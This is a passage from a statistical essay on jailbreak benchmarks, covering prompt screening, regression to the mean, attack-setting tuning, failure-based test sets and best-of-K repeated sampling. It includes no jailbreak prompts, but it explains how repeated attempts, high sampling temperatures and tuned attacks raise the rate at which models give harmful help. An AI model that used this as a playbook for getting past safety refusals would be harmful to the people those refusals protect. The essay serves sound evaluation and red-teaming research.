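The size of the error depends on how many prompts get mixed answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four fairly small models. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (which control how random the word choice is). A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got more than one label. The average was 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal.

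For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model nearly always gives the same answer, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts for nine of those prompts.

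These figures suggest that the error on such sets is usually smaller than in the example. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. In the typical case among those 454, a user could expect to need two attempts, so the model complied about half the time. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a model answers 13% of prompts half the time and never answers the rest. If a test set kept only the prompts the model refused on a single try, the baseline would be 3.5%. That is about the highest baseline possible when 13% of prompts are affected, because the error is largest for prompts the model answers about half the time.

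An error of 3.5 points matters far more for an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on a well-defended model than for one that succeeds half the time. The error would also be larger for some topics. Larsen used keywords to pick out 112 requests for copyrighted material and found a compliance rate of 45.9% on them, with answers that varied far more than on other topics. A tester who kept the copyright requests that a model had refused once would mostly keep requests that it might well answer next time.

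Screening at temperature 0 makes the answers more repeatable, but probably doesn't solve the problem. An attack changes the text of the prompt, and on a borderline request even a pointless change of wording may turn a refusal into an answer.

### Measuring the baseline again

The remedy is to use the screening answers only for screening. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018), which is about studies of people, recommends selecting subjects on one baseline measurement and using another in the analysis. A jailbreak tester can likewise send the plain prompts that passed screening to the target model again, with the same settings and number of attempts as the attacked prompts. In the example, the plain prompts and the useless attack would then both score 15%, and the measured effect would be zero.

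Giving the model each prompt several times during screening also helps. *Regression to the mean* (*International Journal of Epidemiology*, 2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error increases, and averaging several answers reduces that error. Trials of pain treatments have a similar problem when patients join during a flare-up, and *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests assessing patients repeatedly before treatment starts.

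A new baseline makes the comparison between plain and attacked prompts fair, but the prompts are still a selected group. The effect of this selection on the results depends on the screening rule, and the MLCommons jailbreak test used a very different rule from StrongREJECT's.

### How MLCommons chose its 264 prompts

Maple and colleagues started with the public half of AILuminate, which has about 12,000 prompts. They sent each prompt in its plain form to 12 models, and the benchmark's automatic judge marked every answer as safe or unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least two of the 12 answers were marked unsafe. They wanted to make sure that the prompt could elicit harmful content without relying on a single model, which might be unusual.

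This rule removes the prompts that every model refuses, while StrongREJECT keeps only those prompts, so no prompt could pass both screens if they used the same panel of models and the same judge. As a result, the MLCommons set probably under-represents the requests that developers have trained their models to refuse most firmly, even though an attack that worked on those would be especially worrying.

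Within each category of harm, Maple and colleagues then ranked the remaining prompts by the number of safe answers and kept the top 75 as candidates. They wanted prompts that most models recognise as harmful, so that an attack would have some safe behaviour to break. Every remaining prompt had at least two unsafe answers, so prompts with exactly two ranked highest. If a category had 75 or more of these, all its candidates had exactly two unsafe answers.

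Together, the two rules exclude a prompt with one unsafe answer but put a prompt with two at the top of the list. One answer that happens to be unsafe rather than safe, or one mistake by the judge, can therefore move a prompt from exclusion to first place. The rules favour borderline prompts, and whether a borderline prompt gets exactly two unsafe answers is partly luck.

Finally, two reviewers chose 24 of the 75 candidates in each category. They preferred prompts that had a clear harmful aim, were short, direct and grammatical, and would be easy to transform with many different attacks. Choosing prompts that are easy to transform makes the test easier to run, but it may raise the ASR if real requests are often long or awkward to disguise. Choosing short prompts could lower the ASR, since attacks succeeded more often on the HarmBench prompts that come with a passage of context.

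Direct prompts probably lower the baseline. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that prompts with obviously harmful words got somewhat more consistent verdicts, usually refusals, and that prompts of several sentences got less consistent ones. Both correlations were weak, with a magnitude of about 0.2.

### How often false alarms would admit a prompt

The rule of two unsafe answers depends on the judge's accuracy. In a comparison with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. Suppose all 12 models answer a prompt safely and each answer independently has a 37.9% chance of a false alarm. The probability of no false alarms is 0.621¹² = 0.3%, and the probability of exactly one is 12 × 0.379 × 0.621¹¹ = 2.4%. The rule would therefore include the prompt with a probability of about 97%, so it would exclude hardly any prompts.

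But the 37.9% false-alarm rate comes from answers to attacked prompts, which Maple and colleagues describe as harder to judge, and it is too high for answers to plain prompts. The judge flagged only 11.08% of the plain answers in the final test. As long as it flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate on those answers was at most 11.08%, and was that high only if none of them was unsafe. The rate could have been different during screening, which used other models and many more prompts. The table shows how much the screening rate matters.

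| False-alarm rate per answer (%) | Chance that a prompt with 12 safe answers gets in (%) | Chance of exactly two false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| 11.08 | 39.0 | 25.0 |
| 37.9 | 97.3 | 8.1 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% could have a large effect, because models may answer most candidate prompts safely. If 12,000 prompts are spread evenly over AILuminate's 12 categories, each category has 1,000. If 900 of those get only safe answers, about 107 would still pass the screen at a 5% false-alarm rate, 89 of them with exactly two flags. Those 89 would be at the top of the ranking, and there are only 75 places available. At a rate of 1%, only about six would pass.

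These calculations assume that false alarms are independent, but the judge may repeatedly flag safe answers on certain topics. In the extreme case, it flags either all 12 safe answers to a prompt or none. The prompt's chance of getting in then equals the false-alarm rate, so it would be 11% rather than 39% in the third row. A prompt with 12 flags would also rank last.

The judge also misses some unsafe answers. If its 16.4% miss rate applied to plain answers, it would flag both unsafe answers to a prompt with exactly two only 70% of the time (0.836²). The other 30% of such prompts would drop out unless false alarms on other answers brought the count up to two.

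A prompt that enters the set through false alarms may still be a good test item. The reviewers looked for a clear harmful aim, which should have removed most harmless requests. The remaining prompts would be harmful requests that models reliably refuse, which are useful for testing attacks. But the screen would not have worked as its designers intended, and the set would be closer to an unscreened one than their description suggests.

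### What screening can explain in the results

Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points, but the gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure gives all eight models equal weight, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

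Regression to the mean can't produce the overall rise in the way it did in the example with 80 prompts. Maple and colleagues chose the prompts before sending the plain versions to the eight models, so both rates come from answers that weren't used to select the prompts. If an attack has no effect, the two rates should be about equal, whatever the screening rule.

Screening does affect the baseline, though. Every chosen prompt received at least two unsafe answers out of 12 during screening, so the unsafe rate at that stage was at least 16.7% in every category. In the final test, the rate was below 16.7% in eight of the 11 categories. For violent crimes, the judge found three unsafe answers out of 192, compared with the 32 expected at a rate of 16.7%.

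Regression to the mean would produce a fall like this when researchers select prompts for unsafe answers and some of those answers are flukes or false alarms. But the eight tested models may also be safer than the screening panel, whose members Maple and colleagues do not name, and the reviewers may have picked the requests that are easiest to recognise as harmful. The results don't separate these explanations, but they show that two unsafe answers out of 12 were a poor guide to how the tested models would respond, at least for violent crimes.

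The screening rule also helps to make negative gaps possible. A model's gap can't fall further below zero than its baseline rate. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain prompts, an attack can lower that rate by at most two points. MLCommons left more room for negative gaps by requiring some unsafe answers, whereas screening in the style of StrongREJECT would push baselines towards zero and leave almost none.

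None of this explains why the measured success rate fell for three large models. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to understand a disguised request, that the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer, or that the model may detect the attack and refuse for that reason. Only the last would be robustness, and even then the model might also refuse harmless requests in the same disguise. Sending disguised harmless requests would test for that. Maple and colleagues say they may separate refusals of the disguise from refusals of the request in future work.

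For version 0.5 of the benchmark, by contrast, MLCommons reported that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test, and the average gap for text prompts was 19.8 points. The prompts, models, attacks and judge have all changed since, so the difference between versions is not evidence that the new screening rule caused the negative gaps. The three smaller models in the new test have about the same average gap as in version 0.5, which suggests that the choice of models accounts for much of the change.

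The judge could also have contributed to the overall gap. By a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give, the expected share of flagged answers is

detection rate × true unsafe rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true unsafe rate)

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% both with and without an attack, and the judge detects 83.6% of unsafe answers. The measured rates of 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one would then result if the judge wrongly flagged 7.3% of safe answers to plain prompts and 15.2% of safe answers to attacked ones. Some increase in false alarms is plausible because answers to attacked prompts are harder to judge. It is much less plausible that false alarms explain the whole difference, because the same judge would have to produce a gap of 21 points for the small models and negative gaps for some of the large ones.

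Regression to the mean may also exaggerate the differences between categories of harm, because a category whose baseline is low by chance will have a large gap. But most of the variation in baselines is probably real for these prompts. The baselines of the 11 categories have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.3 points with 192 independent answers per category, or 3.5 if different models' answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2. A different screen might still have produced other baselines.

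### Screening on the target model, on other models or not at all

To see the effect of each approach, suppose an attack on the 100 prompts from the first example raises the chance of an answer from 0% to 20% on the prompts that the model always refuses, and from 40% to 70% on the others. The tester measures every baseline again. In the table, "weak spots" are the prompts that the model sometimes answers without the attack.

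| Screening rule | Plain rate (%) | Rate under attack (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 20.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Target model refused once | 15.0 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| Target model refused ten times | 0.2 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| Another model with the same weak spots refused once | 15.0 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| Another model with unrelated weak spots refused once | 20.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 |

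Across all 100 unscreened prompts, the model gives harmful help 45% of the time under attack, and 25 percentage points of that are due to the attack. These are the figures to use for overall risk, provided that the prompts are harmful and represent the target population.

Screening on ten refusals by the target model measures only how often the attack overturns a reliable refusal. That is reasonable to want to know about an attack, but it doesn't measure how safe the model is, because the test leaves out every request that the model sometimes answers without the attack. Screening on a single refusal gives a rate somewhere between these two measures, for a population of prompts that is hard to describe. A tester who also reused the screening answers as the baseline would report a difference of 38.8 points instead of 23.8.

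If the panel consists of other models, its answers don't reveal whether the target model refused a prompt by chance, and they give researchers no reason to record the target's baseline as 0%. The set can still be unrepresentative to the extent that the models share weaknesses. Ailem and colleagues found similar results across models on ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that models usually do share some. A large panel can also be a very strict screen. If each of the nine models on a panel like StrongREJECT's independently answered a prompt with probability 0.4, the prompt would pass the screen only 1% of the time. At a probability of 0.05, it would pass 63% of the time.

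Comparisons between models become unfair when only some of them were on the panel used to screen the prompts. Suppose models A and B each consistently answer 20 of 100 plain prompts, and both answer 10 of the same prompts. Screening on A removes the 20 prompts it answers. A then has a baseline of 0% and B has one of 12.5% (10 out of 80), although they were equally safe on the full set. Souly and colleagues later tested attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were on their panel, and on Llama 3.1 70B, which was not. The GPT models' advantage was probably small, since the panel included the preceding version of Llama and Souly and colleagues report that all three tested models refuse the prompts by default.

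Screening prompts separately for each target model can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose that, without an attack, a weak model answers 60 of 100 prompts and a strong model answers 5. An attack then overturns 10 of the weak model's 40 refusals and 38 of the strong model's 95. Measured only on the prompts each model refused, the ASR is 25% for the weak model and 40% for the strong one. If both models still answer the prompts they answered without the attack, the weak model gives harmful help on 70 of the 100 prompts and the strong one on 43.

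## Building test sets from prompts and attacks that already worked

Testers can also screen in the opposite direction, keeping the prompts that some model answered harmfully. This helps them compare models that rarely fail. If two models answer 0.2% and 0.1% of ordinary harmful requests, a random set of 1,000 prompts will produce about two failures from one and one from the other, far too few to tell the models apart. A set made of past failures will produce many more.

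The drawback is that the set depends on the models that supplied the failures. Let p be the probability that the screening model answers a given prompt harmfully, and let q be the same probability for another model. A prompt enters the set with probability p, so by the selection formula the other model's expected rate on the set is

E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p]

The more weak spots a model shares with the screening model, the more the test set raises its measured rate. Suppose three models each answer 50 of 100 forbidden baking requests with probability 0.4 and never answer the other 50, so all three have a true rate of 20%. The tester tries each request once on model A, keeps the ones it answers, then collects fresh replies from all three models. Model A's expected rate is now 40%. Model B shares 40 of A's 50 weak spots, so its expected rate is 32%. Model C's weak spots are unrelated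 to A's and only 25 overlap, so its expected rate stays at 20%. The tester screened the requests to make the test harder, but the screening also ranks three equally safe models as if they differed in safety.

### Adversarial filtering in ordinary language tests

Early evidence that this happens in practice comes from tests of language understanding. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial filtering, in which a program removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. They used two existing tests of whether one sentence follows from another and two existing multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each of 18 models served in turn as the adversary.

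The filtering works in rounds:

1. The adversary turns each question into a vector.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the vectors, each on a different random part of a separate training set.
3. It deletes every test question that a large enough share of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the last two steps until few questions drop out.

Phang and colleagues then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions. Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Random guessing would score about 33%.

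The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Part of this was probably noise, because the filtered scores on the sentence tests were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. But when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in almost every case and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the weaker models up.

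Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of writing, that model was RoBERTa-Large. It later scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored at about chance. The researchers drew no strong conclusion because few such tests exist.

The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, especially when the adversaries were stronger. A question with a wrong official answer looks hard because good models are marked wrong for answering it correctly. Similarly, prompts can enter a jailbreak test set because a judge mistook safe responses for harmful ones, as could have happened in the MLCommons screen.

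Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, which may reduce the disadvantage for any one model. They don't expect this to solve the problem of disputed answers, since it occurred with every adversary they tried. They also advise against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard the test is.

### A check for bias in a medical benchmark

A filter can also favour the models used to build it. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of medical ethics. Five language models wrote 3,350 harmful questions that violate guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Five other models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, then responded to them, and the researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of these models refused. Four models then used seven jailbreak strategies to turn these questions into conversations. The main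 evaluation tested 22 models on 2,345 of the conversations, and two further models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

Because this filter kept refusals instead of failures, models from the five families might look too safe, which is the opposite of the concern with adversarial filtering. To check, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from those families with three from outside them.

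| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the five families | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Only Claude and GPT scored well above the outsiders, whereas a strong filter effect would probably have raised the scores of all five families. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two families' lead more likely reflects real safety. A comparison of the 15 models with the three outsiders found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but the researchers acknowledge that three models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The 15 models lead by about 1.1 points on average, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 2.11.

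Another of their arguments is weaker. The eight models left after removing Claude and GPT average 5.96, slightly less than the outsiders, but removing the two highest-scoring families would lower the average whether or not the filter had helped them.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether models do better on conversations written by their own family. For each of three families, they compared 300 conversations from the same family with 300 from others, after subtracting each model's and each conversation's average score. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written.

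This could be the effect Phang and colleagues found, where a model does worst on a test built with a close relative. It could also result from the scale. Claude models already average nearly 9 out of 10, so they have little room to improve on easy conversations. If Claude wrote milder conversations than the other writers, the average model might gain 1.5 points on them and Claude models only 0.4, a difference of −1.1. Either way, the check shows no sign that Claude gained an advantage from writing the conversations.

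### How Jailbreak Distillation selects its prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, apply the reverse screen openly, as a way of producing new jailbreak tests whenever old ones become too easy or leak into training data. The procedure, JBDistill, has four parts:

1. **Candidate pool.** Existing attacks transform the 200 plain requests from HarmBench into a large number of attack prompts. The version for single requests uses four attacks.
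2. **Development models.** Four fairly small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) help to generate the candidates and then respond to them.
3. **Selection rule.** The simplest rule ranks candidates by the number of development models they jailbreak and keeps the top 500, breaking ties at random.
4. **Held-out models.** The final test runs on other models, ten in the main experiment and 13 in a wider one.

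Zhang and colleagues define a test's effectiveness as its average ASR on the held-out models. They also measure separability (the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap) and coverage (the share of the 200 base prompts that appear in the test).

| Selection rule | Effectiveness (%) | Separability (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95 |
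| Most development models jailbroken | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 |
| Best candidates for each base prompt in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Best for each base prompt, then best overall | 80.3 | 75.6 | 100 |

The first two rows are unusually clear evidence of how much selection matters, because the ASR differs by 28.7 points even though the pool, the tested models and the judge are the same. The 53.1% is roughly how often a typical candidate works on these models, while the 81.8% is how often the prompts that transferred best between the development models work on them. The 81.8% is useful to someone looking for weaknesses, but it would greatly overstate how often the attacks that produced the pool succeed.

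Choosing attack prompts by their success also changes which base prompts the test contains. Under the simplest rule, the test loses 45 of the 200 base prompts, presumably because few of their disguised versions worked. These may be the requests that models refuse most reliably. Two of the rules guarantee every base prompt a place, although the last rule can still give some base prompts many more places than others.

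The simplest rule produces the hardest test, which is also the worst at telling models apart. It separates only 32 of the 45 pairs that ten models form, while the random choice separates 39. Zhang and colleagues explain that the differences between models shrink when most prompts jailbreak most models.

Ten of the 13 held-out models had a higher ASR than the development models' average, so the selected prompts clearly work on models that weren't used to choose them. Llama 2 7B, which Zhang and colleagues describe as very conservative, lowers the development average, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the prompts transfer.

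To test for bias towards particular families, Zhang and colleagues removed all Llama models, and separately the Gemma model, from the development group and built the test again. They then looked at tested models from the removed family:

| Family removed | Tested model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8 | 93.6 | 6th, unchanged |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1st, unchanged |
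| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2 | 88.6 | 5th to 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 8th, unchanged |

All four rates fell, as you would expect if relatives of the development models had been at a disadvantage. But the changes are small, given that a rate near 90% measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Removing any development model, related or not, also tends to make the selected prompts less effective. Removing a family changed the order of only two or three of the 45 model pairs, compared with four when Zhang and colleagues built a new test without any of the original prompts.

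This is fairly good evidence against a large family effect in JBDistill, perhaps partly because it uses several development models. Rates above 90% also leave little room for differences between families to appear. The check does not test for bias towards ordinary chat models as a group. Llama 3 8B RR, a version with an added defence, has an ASR of only 7%, so success against the four development models does little to predict success against models with that kind of protection.

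### The best of many attack settings

Most attacks have settings, and researchers often try several and keep the one that works best. When they compare settings on a small number of prompts, the best result is usually due partly to luck, so the winning setting tends to do worse on new prompts. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate of its success rate the winner's curse, a form of regression to the mean.

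Suppose an attack has ten settings, each of which succeeds on 30% of baking requests. If a tester tries each setting on 15 requests, the average result is 4.5 successes, but the expected result for the best of the ten is about 7.3, or 49%. On new requests, that setting will still succeed 30% of the time. The table shows the expected best result for other numbers of settings and prompts, assuming independent results.

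| Settings tried | 15 prompts (%) | 100 prompts (%) | 500 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| 10 | 49 | 37 | 33 |
| 20 | 53 | 39 | 34 |

If some settings really are better than others, it still makes sense to choose the one that scored highest, and part of its lead will persist. But it is a mistake to report the score that was used to choose it. A fair comparison between attacks also requires tuning each one the same amount, because trying 20 settings gives more chances of finding a good one than trying three.

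The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark avoided the main error by leaving the prompts used to choose attack settings out of the final test. Maple and colleagues compared each attack's documented settings on about 15 development prompts and three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B) and kept the settings with the highest success rates. Because of this separation, luck on the development prompts doesn't inflate the published attack success rate of 18.65%, although with so few prompts, the chosen settings may often not have been the best. That rate is for attacks tuned for high success, which is reasonable if real attackers would tune them too.

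The models used for tuning may also distort the results. All three belong to earlier generations than most of the large models in the final test, and Maple and colleagues note that attacks optimised for one model do not always work well on others. The settings may therefore suit older models best, which could exaggerate the difference between the larger systems and the smaller ones, whose mean resilience gap was about 21 points. There is no sign of a simple family effect, however, since Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had negative gaps.

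Maple and colleagues intended not to test any model that had helped create or tune the attacks, but they disclose one exception. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B to generate its prompts, and a compressed version of that model was among the eight tested. They discovered the overlap after collecting the responses and kept both the attack and the model, warning that its measured gap may be too high.

They also calculate a limit on the effect of that attack. Let R be the model's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks and a its unsafe rate under that attack. If each attack supplies an equal share of the responses, the rate over the other ten is (11R − a) / 10, which is lower than R by (a − R) / 10. Since a cannot exceed 1, removing the attack can lower the rate by at most (1 − R) / 10, or six points for a model with an unsafe rate of 40%. A change of that size would lower the mean gap of the three smaller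 systems by two points, so the overlap in that attack can't explain their 21-point gap.

But Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the three models used to choose settings for the other attacks, and the limit does not cover this second advantage. Measuring it would require choosing the settings again without Qwen's results. Maple and colleagues plan to check tested models against a list of the models used to build attacks or act as judges before collecting responses for the next version.

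### Attacks accepted after one success

An automated attack may try many versions of a prompt and stop at the first one that a judge marks as successful. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied whether the judge still marks such prompts as successful when it assesses them again. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two judges whose verdicts can vary at random.

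When a prompt needed ten harmful verdicts out of ten to count as a success, instead of one out of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points, depending on the attack, model and judge. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking did not change. Monteuuis and colleagues then changed the attacks to accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the later ten-out-of-ten rate by 12 to 30 points and almost eliminated the drop from the one-verdict rate for most combinations of attack, model and judge.

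Monteuuis and colleagues are only partly right to interpret the decline as evidence that ordinary success rates are inflated. A prompt that gets a harmful verdict 95% of the time would get ten harmful verdicts out of ten only 60% of the time. The ordinary rate estimates the average chance of a harmful verdict, while the stricter rate estimates how often the verdict is consistently harmful, so the difference between them is not simply an error in the ordinary rate.

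The second experiment is better evidence of a selection effect. It suggests that accepting a prompt after one success lets in many borderline cases. Requiring more successes removes some of these, but it also makes the attack keep searching until it finds a more reliable prompt, so the improvement doesn't measure luck alone.

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts consistent, the decline vanished. They therefore attribute the decline to randomness in the judge, not to changes in the target models' behaviour. Repeated verdicts can expose unstable judgements, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

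The exact figures are uncertain because Monteuuis and colleagues refer to an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place but use 1,000 prompts in the formula for their confidence intervals. JailbreakBench, their source, has only 100 harmful prompts. If the set had ten prompts, one changed result would move a run's success rate by ten percentage points. Monteuuis and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to well-protected commercial models.

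### Developers' test sets built from past failures

AI companies use a similar approach to track their own models. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a public report on the product's safety, OpenAI introduced a test called Production Benchmarks. Its recent models had almost perfect scores on the older standard test of requests for forbidden content, so that test could no longer measure small improvements. The GPT-5 card repeated this explanation, and OpenAI described the new test's conversations as "representative of production data", meaning data from real use.

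OpenAI describes the test more carefully in later cards. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it calls the conversations representative of *challenging* examples and says it built the test around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". The card for GPT-5.5 Instant has the same wording, and in both OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". A 10% error rate on these benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that the model mishandles 10% of harmful requests, let alone 10% of all conversations. To estimate either of those rates, a reader would need to know how often such difficult cases occur and how the model does on the rest.

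The same design can make a newer model look like an improvement when it isn't. In the example at the start of this section, suppose A is the old model and B is the new one. They share 40 of their 50 weak spots, and each has a true rate of 20%.

| Test set | Old model (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 20 | 20 |
| Requests the old model answered | 40 | 32 |
| Requests the new model answered | 32 | 40 |

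On a set built from the old model's failures, the new model seems to give a fifth fewer harmful answers. A set built from the new model's failures would make the old model look safer by the same amount. Companies can easily build the first set before a release, but they can build the second only once the new model exists.

If the company reused the failed replies that got requests into the set, the old model's failure rate would be 100%, and the apparent improvement would be much larger. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that comparison values for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values at launch. Generating new replies from the old models removes most of the luck in selecting individual failures, but the set still covers the old models' weak spots and misses any that are new in later models.

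Training on the known failures can widen the difference, just as training on a published prompt set can, so it matters whether a company built a test before or after training the model. Shortly after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The same information would help readers interpret results on tests built from past failures.

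Such sets also show real improvement, sometimes accurately. If a new model is vulnerable to the same requests as the old one but half as likely to answer each of them, the rate falls from 20% to 10% on random requests and from 40% to 20% on the old failures. The relative reduction is the same on both sets, but the reduction in percentage points is twice as large on the old failures. The fairness of OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests therefore depends on which models supplied the failures. If they all came from models older than Sol, the set wasn't selected using either model's failures, and the comparison is fairer than if many came from Sol.

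A company could reduce the problem by searching equally hard for failures in the old and new models, adding the new model's failures to the set, and testing both models again. It could also report a separate estimate for ordinary use. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI does this by using simulated deployment to forecast changes in forbidden content. Such a forecast estimates how often failures will occur, while the set of hard cases is better for checking whether known problems have returned.

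## How repeated attempts change the effect of prompt choice

Someone who gets a refusal can ask again. Many jailbreak studies allow for this by making K attempts on each prompt and counting the prompt as broken if any attempt succeeds. The share of prompts broken is the best-of-K rate. A prompt set that gives the right rate for one attempt can give a badly wrong rate for 50, because the best-of-K rate also depends on how the chance of success varies across the prompts.

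### The best-of-K formula

Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given prompt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The rate for the whole set is the average over its prompts:

best-of-K rate = E[1 − (1 − p)ᴷ]

Suppose the baking tester has three sets of 100 requests. In set A, every request succeeds 10% of the time. In set B, ten requests always succeed and the other 90 never do. In set C, 50 requests each succeed 20% of the time and the other 50 never do.

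| Attempts per request | Set A (%) | Set B (%) | Set C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

For two attempts, the effect of the spread has a simple form. Since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and the average of p² is the square of the mean m plus the variance,

best-of-2 rate = 2m − m² − variance of p

The variance of p is 0 in set A and 0.09 in set B, which gives success rates of 19% and 10%. With many attempts, the success rate depends mostly on how many prompts have a p close to zero, because almost all the others will have succeeded.

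Filtering the requests can therefore greatly change the best-of-K rate without changing the one-attempt rate. Suppose a tester starts with sets A and B combined, which have a best-of-50 rate of 54.7%. To make the results repeatable, the tester tries each request many times and deletes those with mixed results. Only set B remains, and the best-of-50 rate falls to 10%. If the tester instead deleted the requests that always gave the same result, considering them uninformative, only set A would remain and the best-of-50 rate would rise to 99.5%. The one-attempt rate is 10% in all three cases.

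With K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ replaces p in the selection formula, and the bias becomes Cov(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, s) / E[s]. Inclusion can be uncorrelated with success on one attempt but strongly correlated with success within 50.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to check a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and co-workers, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival attack. Huang's attack left the prompts unchanged but collected 392 answers to each, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words, while the rival attack collected one answer per prompt. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

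Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. If every prompt had a 20% chance of success, 49 attempts would succeed at least once on nearly all of them under any setting, so the change must have come from the spread of p, the chance of success on a single attempt, across prompts.

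The per-prompt results confirm this. At low temperatures, answers vary little, so most prompts nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, as in set B. Raising the temperature made success less likely on many prompts but gave a small chance of success to prompts that had almost none. This made the same 100 prompts somewhat less like set B and more like set A. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the spread wasn't the only cause there.

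Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues, many of which are arguably harmless. With 50 answers per question at a temperature of 2.0 and no jailbreak, the success rate was 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for plain questions asked once and 88% for their best attack on this model, with about 50 attempts. The attack seems to add 57 points compared with asking once, but only 5 compared with asking 50 times. The 5-point difference is rough because the two teams used different judges, but most of the other attacks scored below 60%, well under the 83% for plain questions asked 50 times.

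A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. When they had asked once, none of the requests succeeded under any of their three judges. The best-of-100 rates were very different:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 (%) |
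|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no refusal phrase) | 100 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80 |
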